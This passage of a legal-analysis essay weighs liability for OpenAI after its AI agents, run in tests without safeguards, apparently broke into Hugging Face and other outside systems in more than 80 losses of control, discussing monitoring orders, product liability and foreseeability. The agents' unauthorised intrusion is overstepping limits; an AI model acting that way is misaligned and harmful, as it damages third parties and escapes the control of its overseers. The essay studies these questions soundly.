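LASST has asked for an order that forbids OpenAI from "knowingly" entering computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. That would do little about an attack that OpenAI does not know is happening. An order to monitor every test continuously, and to stop any test when the monitoring fails, would be more useful because OpenAI would violate it by failing to take these precautions, even if no one had been hurt yet.

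But judges are not experts in testing AI models, and an overly strict order could do harm. Laboratories test models without safeguards partly to find out what the models can do, so if a court made such tests impractical, OpenAI might release a system without discovering how dangerous it was. This is a good argument against a general ban on the tests, but a much weaker one against requiring someone to watch them.

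Some critics also think officials use public nuisance law to regulate industries when legislatures have chosen not to. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because a manufacturer does not control a drug after selling it. The ruling does not bind California's courts, and it would help OpenAI less than it helped Johnson & Johnson, because OpenAI was still running the agents when they attacked.

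### If OpenAI had released the system

Suppose OpenAI had sold the same system, and a customer's agent had broken into Hugging Face while doing an ordinary task. Hugging Face could argue that the product had a defective design or lacked a proper warning. Claimants already make such arguments about ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for instance, pleads both kinds of defect alongside negligence.

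Florida has also sued over ChatGPT, alleging negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. It seeks remedies including damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls it unusual to treat a chatbot as both a product and a public nuisance. The nuisance claim seems weaker than the product claim, since a company has less control over a chatbot in millions of homes than over an agent in its own tests.

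A release would also make the customer a possible defendant. OpenAI could argue that the customer had given the agent too much freedom or ignored its instructions, and a jury might divide the blame between them. Hugging Face might still recover little, because strict product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property.

If California is right that OpenAI adds safeguards before release, product liability begins to apply just as the system becomes safer. The rule gives OpenAI a reason to make the finished product safe, but much less reason to prevent harm during earlier tests, when the safeguards are off.

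### Whether the next incident is foreseeable

The figure of more than 80 losses of control is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew in July than it first appears. California says that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since the one on Hugging Face. Stanciuc mentions earlier cases at RubyGems, a software repository, and at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. If OpenAI discovered one of these in September, it cannot show what the company knew in July. It could still show what the company should have known, if reasonable monitoring would have revealed it sooner.

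A later incident that harmed someone outside OpenAI would be different, because the company could hardly describe it as a surprise. Suppose OpenAI's new safeguards prevent nine out of ten losses of control, and it then repeats the amount of testing that produced the first 80. It should expect about eight more, though most might harm nobody outside the company. If losses of control occur independently, the chance that none occurs is only about 0.03%.

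Other laboratories would have the same difficulty once they had read the published reports. They could still argue, perhaps correctly, that they took every reasonable precaution. A court would then have to ask whether they should have run the test at all, a kind of question Shavell thought courts seldom try to answer.
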